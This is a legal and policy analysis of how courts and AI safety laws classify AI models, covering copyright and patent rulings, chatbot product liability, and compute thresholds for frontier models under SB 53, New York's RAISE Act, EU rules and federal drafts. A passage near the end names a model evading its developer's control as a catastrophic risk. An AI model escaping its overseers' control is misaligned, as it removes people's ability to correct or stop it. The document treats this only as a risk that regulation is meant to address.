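The artists in *Andersen v Stability AI* relied instead on the term "copies", which US law defines as material objects in which a work is fixed by any method, now known or later developed, and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with a machine. The artists alleged that Stable Diffusion contained their pictures in mathematical form. They cited research in which people had extracted training images from such models, and a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte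 file that could recreate any of them.

In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the claim proceed. He held that a model can contain a work as a mathematical representation, and that the change of medium did not bar the claim at that stage. A US judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiff's plausible factual allegations are true, so Orrick did not decide whether Stable Diffusion actually contains the pictures. Taken literally, the chief executive's statement is hard to reconcile with the expert evidence in London, where nobody thought that a file of that size could hold every training image.

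### Why the answers differ

| Case | Legal term | What the court had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty | "Infringing copy" | Both sides agreed that the weights stored no Getty photograph | Not a copy |
| GEMA | "Reproduction", in any form | Simple prompts produced the lyrics | The model contains copies |
| Kadrey (2023 ruling) | "Derivative work" | A general claim about the whole model | Claim dismissed |
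| Andersen | "Copies" | Allegations that the court had to assume were true | Claim continues |

The London and Munich courts reached different results mostly because the evidence differed. Getty conceded that the model did not store its photographs, whereas GEMA proved that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics. The lyrics were also much more likely to leave a trace, because a popular lyric is short and appears on many websites, while one photograph among billions may have little effect on the weights. The role of evidence is even clearer when Getty is compared with Andersen, since both cases concern versions of Stable Diffusion. The London court had heard experts at trial, while the California court had only read a complaint.

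The wording matters more in the American cases. A language model is hard to see as an adaptation of one novel among the millions of texts it was trained on. The narrower claim that a passage from that novel can be recovered from the weights could be true even if the model as a whole resembles no book. The plaintiffs in Kadrey might have done better with the term "copies", though the later evidence about Llama suggests they would have struggled to prove it.

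The judges may also disagree about what it means to store something. Smith described weights as patterns learnt from images, and contrasted them with a chip that holds the data itself. It did not matter to the Munich court that the model breaks a lyric up into parameters, as long as someone can retrieve the lyric. Both descriptions fit the technology, because a network can learn general patterns with most of its weights and memorise particular items with the rest. A London case about a memorised photograph would show whether the courts disagree. Smith's reasoning would allow a finding of infringement in such a case, since she required only that the article contain a copy at some point.

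### Is a neural network a program?

Section 1 of the UK's Patents Act 1977 excludes "a program for a computer" from patent protection, but only where the application relates to a program "as such". Emotional Perception AI applied to patent a system that recommends music. The company trained a neural network on pairs of tracks, using written descriptions to work out how similar each pair would seem to a listener. Training adjusted the network until it could estimate that similarity from measurable properties of the sound. The system could then recommend a track that should feel similar to one the user liked, even if the recommended track had no written description.

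The patent office rejected the application in 2022. The High Court overturned that decision in 2023, largely because no human had written the network's instructions as a programmer would. In 2024 the Court of Appeal restored the refusal. It defined a computer as a machine that processes information, and a program as a set of instructions for a computer to do something. Weights are a program under that definition, even though training produced them.

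In *Emotional Perception AI v Comptroller General of Patents*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court agreed that a neural network is a program for a computer, but the company still won its appeal. The court abandoned the test that British courts had used since 2006 to decide whether an invention was excluded from patenting, and adopted the European Patent Office's approach. Under that approach, an invention that involves hardware, even an ordinary computer, is not excluded as a program "as such". The application went back to the patent office to consider the other requirements for a patent, such as whether the invention was obvious.

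The broad meaning of "program" therefore did not hurt the company, because the words "as such" narrowed the exclusion so much. The decision is also easy to reconcile with the copyright cases, since weights can be instructions to a machine and still contain a memorised song, just as an ordinary program can include a copied picture.

### Is a chatbot a product?

If the law treats something as a product, its maker may have to pay for injuries caused by a defect even if the maker wasn't careless. *Garcia v Character Technologies* tested whether this rule applies to a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google.

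Florida's strict product liability comes from court decisions, so the court had no statutory definition of "product" to apply. Those decisions developed around physical goods, and American courts have generally refused to treat ideas and expression as products. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that the complaint was really about what the characters said.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the alleged lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas and expression in the conversations. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot because training is part of the design and also determines what the chatbot writes. Conway did not have to resolve that difficulty because she was deciding only whether the case could continue.

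She also allowed a claim against Google as a component maker, based on allegations that the app relied on Google's language model technology. A model's maker could therefore face a product liability claim even if only the finished app is the product. The families suing Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

In the EU, Article 4 of the Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) defines "product" as all movable things and includes electricity, digital manufacturing files, raw materials and software. The preamble gives AI systems as an example of software and specifies that software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to govern older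 ones.

The directive does not mention AI models separately from systems. Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier sections, supplies its model to a firm that builds a tutoring app, and a defect in the model leads the app to injure a pupil. The app is software and so a product. The model is at least a component, because the directive defines components to include intangible items that a manufacturer integrates into a product. The pupil could claim against the app's maker and probably against Halden too.

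A bare weights file that anyone can download is harder to classify. The preamble excludes information from the directive's scope, including the content of media files and "mere source code". Like source code, weights do nothing until other software runs them, but they then function as a finished program. Because the directive also aims to compensate injured people, treating weights as software seems the better reading. Developers who release free and open-source software outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can also become liable as its manufacturer.

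### Using these rulings to read a safety statute

Stable Diffusion could be a program in patent law and a product under the EU directive without being a copy of Getty's photographs. These answers are consistent because the laws have different purposes. Copyright protects authors from people who exploit their work, and product liability compensates people after an injury. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and report risks before a catastrophe happens, and its definition of a "frontier model" does not depend on whether the model has memorised anyone's work.

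Applying a conclusion from one field of law to another could be a serious mistake. In Getty, a user who reached the model through a hosted service did not import anything. A developer could not use that to argue that a safety law excludes hosted access, because selling hosted access counts as deployment under SB 53, and Recital 97 of the EU AI Act lists access through a programming interface among the ways to place a model on the market. Most people use the leading models through hosted services, so a safety law that adopted the copyright rule would miss most of their use.

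A court can more safely borrow another court's method of interpretation. Smith refused to apply the definition of "infringing copy" without regard to the ordinary meaning of "copy", reasoning that legislators seldom choose a defined term as an arbitrary label. The same approach could help a court interpret SB 53, which defines a model as a kind of "system". A court that gave weight to the ordinary meaning of "model" might exclude tools the developer had attached, while one that read the definition strictly literally might include them. British decisions do not bind California's courts, which have their own rules of interpretation.

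GEMA's method of proof may be useful too. The Munich court drew a conclusion about the inside of a model from its answers to simple questions, without needing an explanation of what each parameter does. A regulator could use similar evidence to show that a model matches the most advanced ones, which is the EU's test for systemic risk. The finding itself would not apply there, because it concerns particular lyrics in two models.

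Smith quoted Lord Wilberforce's warning that courts may extend a statute's words to new facts of the same kind but "cannot fill gaps" by guessing what Parliament would have done. "Any medium" was broad enough to include cloud storage, which did not exist in 1988. But SB 53's compute threshold is a fixed number, so no court could stretch it to cover a dangerous model that falls just below.

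## How did "frontier model" come to mean 10^26 operations, and how are they counted?

SB 53's figure of 10^26 operations comes from a federal order that is no longer in force. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the government when they developed a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this mainly by function, as a large, general model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A company could not easily tell in advance whether its model would fit that definition, so the order added an interim test until the Commerce Department wrote a better one. The test covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time.

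Companies with models above the threshold had to report their training plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the weights. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. The largest version of ESM3, the protein model discussed earlier, exceeded it. None of the later US texts kept this lower threshold.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rules. By then California's legislature had copied the interim figure into a bill.

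### California replaces a cost test with a revenue test

That bill was SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It used the term "covered model," which included a newly trained model if training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A separate rule dealt with fine-tuned versions. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute figure, but not the cost figure, which would only have risen with inflation. Lowering the compute threshold therefore would not have extended the bill to newly trained models that cost less than $100 million.

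A cost floor also excludes more models as computing gets cheaper. If H100 chips run at half their rated speed, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours. The bill would have covered a model trained at an assumed price of $2 an hour, for a total of $112 million, but not an identical model trained at $1.75 an hour, for $98 million.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it singled out models by size and cost. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the compute threshold and dropped the cost test. It also narrowed the definition by requiring a frontier model to be a foundation model, with broad training data and general output. SB 53 therefore excludes a model that only designs proteins, which SB 1047 would have covered if the model were large and expensive enough.

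SB 53 still uses a financial threshold, but it is now based on the company's revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before the legislature finished with the bill, lists several late amendments made to address opponents' concerns. The amendments raised the threshold for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million in annual revenue and removed foundation models below the compute threshold, which an earlier version had included. They also removed the Attorney General's proposed power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and instead directed the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature.

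### New York passes one definition and replaces it

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a definition closer to SB 1047's. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model could qualify as a frontier model in two ways:

- Training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost exceeded $100 million.
- The developer made the model by distilling one that met the first test, at a compute cost above $5 million.

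"Compute cost" meant only the cost of "the final training run", at published cloud prices. Failed experiments therefore did not count towards the $100 million threshold. The phrase "final training run" is less clear for a model that went through pre-training and then a long period of reinforcement learning. A developer could have argued that only the last stage was the final run, which might have put an expensive model below the threshold.

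The distillation clause would have caught few cheap copies of powerful models, because the Act's duties fell only on "large developers". A large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a leading model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer, so it would have had no duties. The clause mattered mainly for the smaller models that large companies distil from their own. It also did not cover a model distilled from a distilled model.

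Governor Hochul signed this version in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained of broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the original article and adopts California's definition almost word for word. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment drops both the cost threshold and the distillation clause.

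The amendment extended the law to models that use more than 10^26 operations but cost less than $100 million, and to companies with little revenue, although these companies have lighter duties. The law no longer covers distilled models that do not reach 10^26 operations themselves, or very large models that are too specialised to be foundation models. Articles that give New York a $100 million cost test describe the old text, as does the table in Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, which predates the amendment.

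### Illinois and the federal drafts

The engrossed text of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's definition of a frontier model, including the rule on counting, but defines a frontier developer slightly differently. California includes a person who has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power, while the Illinois text refers to someone who trains, or begins to train, a model "using" that much. A company halfway through a training run that plans to pass the threshold is clearly a frontier developer in California, but in Illinois it could argue that it isn't one yet.

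Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The draft keeps the 10^26 threshold but defines an AI model as a set of parameter values or weights, which is much narrower than California's "system". It also treats a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $50 million in the previous year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) identifies this condition as a departure from the state laws. Under the draft, a start-up that had raised billions from investors and trained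 an enormous model, but had not yet sold anything, would have no duties as a frontier developer.

The two representatives introduced a narrower bill on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) removes the $50 million floor for ordinary frontier developers, so the start-up would count as a frontier developer. However much it spent, it would not be a "large" frontier developer until its revenue over three years passed $50 million.

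The FRONTIER Act would also let an official in the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold by regulation, but not lower it. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's own criteria. The official must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". More efficient algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but only Congress could do that.

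| Text | Compute test | Other condition on the model | Size test for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None in the interim test | None |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26, adjustable from 2027 | Cost above $100 million | None |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Foundation model | $500 million revenue for the heavier duties |
| RAISE as passed, 2025 (replaced) | 10^26, or distilled from such a model | Cost above $100 million, or $5 million if distilled | $100 million total compute cost for any duty |
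| RAISE as amended, 2026, and Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Foundation model | Same as SB 53 |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | 10^26 | Foundation model | $50 million revenue for any duty, $500 million for the heavier ones |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 (pending) | 10^26, which an official may raise | Foundation model | "Large": $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending over three years; "very large": $5 billion and $10 billion |

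The White House has moved away from defining frontier models by compute. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework under which developers work with the government before a wider release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, a "covered frontier model" is one that reaches a certain level of cyber capability on a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. This test directly measures an ability that worries the government. But a company that cannot see the benchmark cannot tell whether its model is covered, which would be a serious defect in a law with penalties.

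### The EU's rebuttable presumption

Under the US statutes, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, even if its developer shows that it is harmless or mediocre. In the EU, the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 can contest the presumption that the model is among the most advanced.

The European Commission's GPAI guidelines make the presumption difficult to rebut. The provider has the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished. Its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and its duties continue while the Commission considers those arguments. The provider cannot rely on safety measures to rebut the presumption. A model as capable as the best ones stays in the class even if it has excellent filters, which can only help the provider meet its duty to reduce the risk.

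The Commission will look at how far the model exceeds the threshold and how it compares with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations therefore has a better chance than one trained with 9 × 10^25. Its chance also increases each year as the most advanced models improve. A provider that succeeds must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

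The Commission can also adjust the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. No agency has that power under SB 53.

### What SB 53 counts

SB 53 has one sentence on how to count operations, and New York and Illinois copied it. In the text on Counsel Stack, the total "shall include" the original training run, as well as later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model".

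The main effect is that compute accumulates across versions. Suppose Halden, the invented company, trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and releases it. Six months later, it improves the model with another 3 × 10^25. The new version totals 1.1 × 10^26 operations and is a frontier model, although neither stage reached the threshold by itself. Without this rule, a developer could stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages. If Halden instead trained a new model from random weights, the count would restart at zero.

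The Act does not define "material." The word "other" suggests that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are examples of material modifications, so Halden might argue that a trivial round of fine-tuning does not count. This will rarely matter, since trivial fine-tuning uses little compute, but it could decide whether a model very close to the 10^26 threshold is a frontier model.

"Shall include" creates more doubt because it makes the listed items compulsory without making the list complete. Halden might use an older model to write millions of practice problems for the new one. Writing them is not obviously part of a "training run", but the new model could not have learned from the problems if they had not been written. SB 53 does not settle whether the operations used to write them count toward the 10^26.

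The federal drafts may have made the sentence worse. They replace "material modifications" with "substantial modification", which they define elsewhere as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Read literally, the clause would count some changes that use no training compute, like releasing weights, and might leave out a new training technique that does not change how the developer offers the model.

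### What the GPAI guidelines count

The Commission answers many of these questions for the EU in its guidelines. A provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the guidelines also cover particular cases.

| Computing power used for | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes |
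| Training other models whose weights the developer merged or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave | No |
| Research that improves the model only through what the staff learn | No |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model, which grades answers during reinforcement learning | No |

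The compute used to generate discarded synthetic data counts if the developer selected its training data from a set that included it. If Halden generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. If the experiment fails and Halden discards all the data, none of the compute counts.

Under the rule on teachers, a distilled model can stay well below the threshold even if its teacher is far above it. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens to train a student with 20 billion parameters. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so the teacher uses about 2 × 10^24 operations. Training the student on that text takes about 1.2 × 10^23. The total is about a fifth of the EU threshold, and nearly all of it comes from generating the text. If the text were already public,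 only the student's training would count.

These rules apply when a provider checks whether its model exceeds 10^25. For the lower figure of 10^23, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so the same model can correctly have a different total for each check.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Providers estimate the number of operations rather than counting each one. The guidelines describe two ways to do this and allow any other method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent.

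The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

The formula is C = N × L × H × U, where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H each chip's maximum operations per second and U the average share of that maximum the chips achieve. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which can each perform 989 trillion operations per second. At 50 percent utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

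The architecture-based method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

As with ESM3, training operations are estimated as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Of the six operations per parameter for each token, about two are used to make the model's prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, so using the full parameter count for them would give far too high a figure.

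The guidelines count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by using less precise arithmetic. The US texts have a similar effect because they count both integer and floating-point operations.

### A worked example

Suppose Halden plans a new dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The architecture-based formula gives:

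6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU threshold and about a third of California's. Halden can calculate the total before it starts training, and under the guidelines it should do so if it intends to sell the model in the EU. Its notification to the Commission must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how Halden calculated it.

The hardware-based method should give roughly the same answer. With 20,000 H100 chips at 50 percent utilisation, pre-training would take about 42 days. If the chips ran that long at only 40 percent utilisation, the total would be about 2.9 × 10^25 operations. Both this total and the earlier one exceed the EU threshold.

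Halden then spends another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning:

3.6 × 10^25 + 7 × 10^25 = 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP

The model is now above both thresholds. Halden became a frontier developer in California when pre-training began if it had already planned the extra training, and later if it had not, because SB 53 includes a person who "intends to use" enough computing power.

The model exceeds California's threshold by only 6 percent. If Halden's estimate for reinforcement learning were a tenth lower, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25 and SB 53 would not apply. SB 53 contains no margin of error, but the 30 percent margin that the EU accepts would put the true figure between about 7.4 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26.

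Companies and regulators could disagree more over what reinforcement learning includes. Much of the computing power at this stage is used to write the model's answers rather than to update its weights. Suppose the writing took 5 × 10^25 of Halden's operations and the updates took 2 × 10^25. If Halden counted only the updates, its total would be 5.6 × 10^25, well below California's threshold. That would be a weak reading of SB 53, since this kind of training can't work unless the model writes answers. The EU's rule on private synthetic data also supports counting both. But no California court or regulator has ruled on the question, and reinforcement learning now makes up a large enough share of training for the answer to affect real companies.

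### Why outsiders can rarely check the figures

To repeat this calculation for a real model, an outsider needs either its parameter count and the number of training tokens, or the number of chips, their running time and their utilisation. Developers that publish their weights reveal the parameter count, and some also disclose the number of tokens, so outsiders can estimate pre-training compute fairly well. Outsiders usually know much less about reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. For a closed model, they may have to guess every number.

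The laws do little to fill this gap for the public. SB 53 doesn't require developers to include a compute figure in their transparency reports. In the EU, developers notify the Commission, which can back its requests for information with fines but must protect trade secrets. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed a disclosure statement with the state. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, so the list will show which companies accept that they are covered, but not how they counted their compute.

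A rough estimate is enough for a model trained with 10^27 operations, which is well over the threshold. For a model near 10^26, the classification can depend on whether the developer counted the discarded data and the answers written during reinforcement learning. But a company that puts its own total at 9.9 × 10^25 has no frontier model under SB 53, so it does not have to send California the calculation.

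## Which powerful models and developers do these definitions miss, and what would catch them?

Even if every developer counted operations honestly and in the same way, a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss some capable models, because it measures only the computing power used in training, and a model's abilities also depend on other things. Ziosi and colleagues explain that SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. If a dangerous model falls outside the definitions, the state may never receive the evidence that the definitions need changing.

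### Distilled models

SB 53's counting rule, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, covers compute from a model's original training run and from later changes that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A distilled model usually has its own original training run. The teacher's training produced a different model, so that compute doesn't count towards the student's total. The European Commission states the same result explicitly in its GPAI guidelines.

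Suppose Halden, the invented company, has $600 million in revenue and a teacher model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It distils a student using 2 × 10^24 operations in total. Halden is a large frontier developer because of the teacher, but its safety framework only has to cover its frontier models, and Halden can release the student without a transparency report. It wouldn't have to report a disaster involving the student either, because the bill only encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving foundation models below the threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

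This matters more when the student keeps more of the teacher's ability. Curl (2025) writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that a distilled model can rival its teacher with far less training compute. That claim concerns general ability, and a student might still lose the specialised knowledge that worries legislators most.

Halden could also argue that a second assessment would add little because it has already assessed the teacher, which is at least as capable. This argument is fairly good if the student runs on Halden's servers behind the same safeguards. It is weaker if Halden keeps the teacher private but publishes the student's weights, because strangers can then remove the safeguards. It fails if another company made the student, since that company may not have assessed anything.

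### Computing power used after training

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and its counting rule lists only forms of training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds in the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary approach, and finds that all three ignore inference. The EU is a partial exception, because a provider must count the operations a model uses to generate private training data. But no regime counts the operations a finished model uses to answer customers.

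Ansari gives a hypothetical example in which a model needs 10^26 training operations to gain an ability if it answers in a single pass, but only 10^24 if it makes repeated attempts or reasons at length. The actual reduction in training probably varies a lot between tasks, because extra attempts help most when answers can be checked, as in programming.

Adding inference to the total would not work, because cumulative inference measures a model's popularity much better than its danger. A model with 20 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^10 operations for each token it generates. If a popular service produced 10 trillion tokens a day with that model, it would pass 10^26 operations in about 250 days, even if customers only used it for help with emails. A single task that took a million tokens of reasoning would add only 4 × 10^16 operations, a negligible share of the total.

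It makes more sense to account for inference when testing a model. SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk, and a competent assessor would give the model plenty of time and tools. But nobody has to assess models below the threshold.

Governments could also supervise inference where it happens, mostly in cloud companies' data centres. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models, and judged that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. But Ansari assumed for this rating that the company running the model cooperates, and considered none of the twenty adequate against a hostile state running its own model. Inspecting individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than inspecting a training run does.

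### Cheaper training

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. If the first model with that ability takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations, an equivalent model will take 8 × 10^25 a year later and 10^25 after four years. SB 53 would cover the first model but none of these later ones, even though more companies could afford to train them.

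The DeepSeek models that the Carnegie Endowment discussed fell below California's threshold but still caused concern. They are imperfect evidence for this gap, because government testing showed that they were easy to hijack, which is a different problem from being highly capable.

One argument for the fixed threshold is that the first, expensive model gives everyone a warning. Its developer must assess it, the public can read a summary, and governments have a few years to prepare before cheap versions arrive. This is reasonable for risks that people can reduce in that time, for example by fixing vulnerable software. It is less convincing for biological weapons, where defences may take much longer to build and each additional developer makes carelessness more likely.

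### Well-funded developers with few sales

SB 53's strictest duties apply only to a frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a laboratory could raise $5 billion, spend most of it on training and still fall below the threshold because it has little to sell.

Such a laboratory could easily afford to train a frontier model with investors' money. At the chip price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million, not counting staff and failed experiments.

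The preceding-year rule also delays the heavier duties. If Halden earned $300 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027, it would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028. Until then it would have only the lighter duties, such as not making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need, for example, an anonymous internal channel for employees' safety concerns.

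Counting affiliates closes part of this gap. SB 53 defines an affiliate by control, so a laboratory with no sales counts as large if its parent company earns billions. An investor that does not control the laboratory is not an affiliate, however much it has invested. Control can be hard to judge when one company is a major customer, supplier and shareholder of the laboratory.

The Carnegie Endowment describes combining a developer threshold with a model threshold as a way to cover the largest companies and riskiest models without burdening smaller ones. A company with few sales probably has few users, which limits the harm from misuse. But SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, which could happen at a company with no customers.

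The revenue test can also cover companies that legislators were not thinking about. Curl notes that Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service and had to count the computation from Alibaba's original training, it might technically become a large frontier developer. The total would also have to exceed 10^26 operations, and Curl says Alibaba has not disclosed how many it used.

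### How many models will exceed the threshold?

Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls the likely result "scope creep", in which the law gradually covers more developers without any change to its text.

By 2030, a model just above California's threshold may be far below the frontier. The Assembly committee cited a projection that the largest training runs in 2030 will use about 10,000 times as much compute as those of 2023. Even if the largest model of 2023 had used only 10^25 operations, the largest model of 2030 would at that rate use 10^29, a thousand times the threshold.

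A fixed threshold can therefore become too low to identify frontier models and too high to identify dangerous ones. The Institute for Law and AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments sent to the experts advising Governor Newsom, warned that "the error may be in both directions". The experts seem to have agreed in their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). According to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the report concluded that static thresholds may miss risky smaller models and overregulate harmless larger ones.

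A company writes one safety framework for all its frontier models but must publish a transparency report for each new one. For a developer with less than $500 million in revenue, the report is short and can be part of a document it already planned to publish. Critics fear that compliance costs will grow with the number of models. Epoch's figures count models rather than companies, and one company may release many models. Even so, these requirements seem unlikely to be a serious burden on a company that can afford 10^26 operations.

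Over-inclusion burdens developers more when the duties are heavier. The EU applies stricter duties from a threshold ten times lower, and Illinois will require audits of large frontier developers. California may also go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement by the Governor, sets out recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout development and a state power to order emergency shutdowns. If the legislature adopts them, developers with harmless models just above the threshold will have much more reason to complain.

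### Why keep a compute threshold?

Compute is still a good first filter, mainly because it is easy to apply. A developer can estimate the figure before training, and the great majority can see immediately that they are nowhere near 10^26 operations. They don't have to test anything or hire a lawyer to find out whether the law covers them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer to define frontier AI by performance, but acknowledge that imperfect proxies such as compute and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

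Large training runs also produce evidence outside the developer's own records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats a common argument that these runs are detectable because they need a lot of electricity and physical infrastructure. Cloud companies already record chip types and chip-hours for billing, so a regulator could use those records to check a rough compute total. The records would not cover a developer's own data centres, and one cloud company's records would not show the total for work split among several.

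The EU and the UK rely on figures that developers report themselves, as the US did under Biden's order. Ansari found that none of the three had set up an independent technical way to check those figures. Chips that securely count their own operations would help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

A filter needs a second step, and the usual proposal is to review the models above the threshold more closely. That would release harmless large models from the stricter duties, but it would miss distilled or unusually efficient models below the threshold, so a law needs another way to cover those.

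The EU deals with both problems, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. California has neither procedure.

### Other ways to draw the line

Legislators could add one of the following tests to SB 53's compute threshold or replace the threshold with it. The second column assumes they add it.

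| Test | What it would bring in | What it would still miss | Who could check it | Could a developer know before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the teacher's compute | Models distilled from frontier models | Gains from inference and efficiency | The developer, if it also made the teacher | Usually |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Any model that shows them | Abilities that testers fail to find | Testers with good access to the model | No |
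| Compare with the best models | Distilled and efficient models near the frontier | Dangerous models that have fallen behind | Anyone, if the model is publicly available | Only roughly |
| Measure the company's AI spending | Rich laboratories with few sales | Cheap models from small companies | Financial auditors | Yes |

Curl suggests that California may need to include the teacher model's compute in a distilled model's total, as New York's original RAISE Act in effect did for some models. Halden's student model would then have a total of about 3.02 × 10^26 operations and count as a frontier model.

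The definition would also cover every other student model trained from the same teacher, including one small enough to run on a phone and suggest replies to text messages. Setting a minimum size or ability for the student would prevent this, but the definition would then need a second threshold.

Verification is straightforward when one company made both models. If Halden learned from another company's model, Halden and the regulator might not know how much compute that model took. The rule would also need a limit for public text, because the web now contains a lot of AI-written text and a developer that trains on web pages cannot trace each one to its source. It would be much more practical to count only teacher models that the developer deliberately used and knew to be frontier models.

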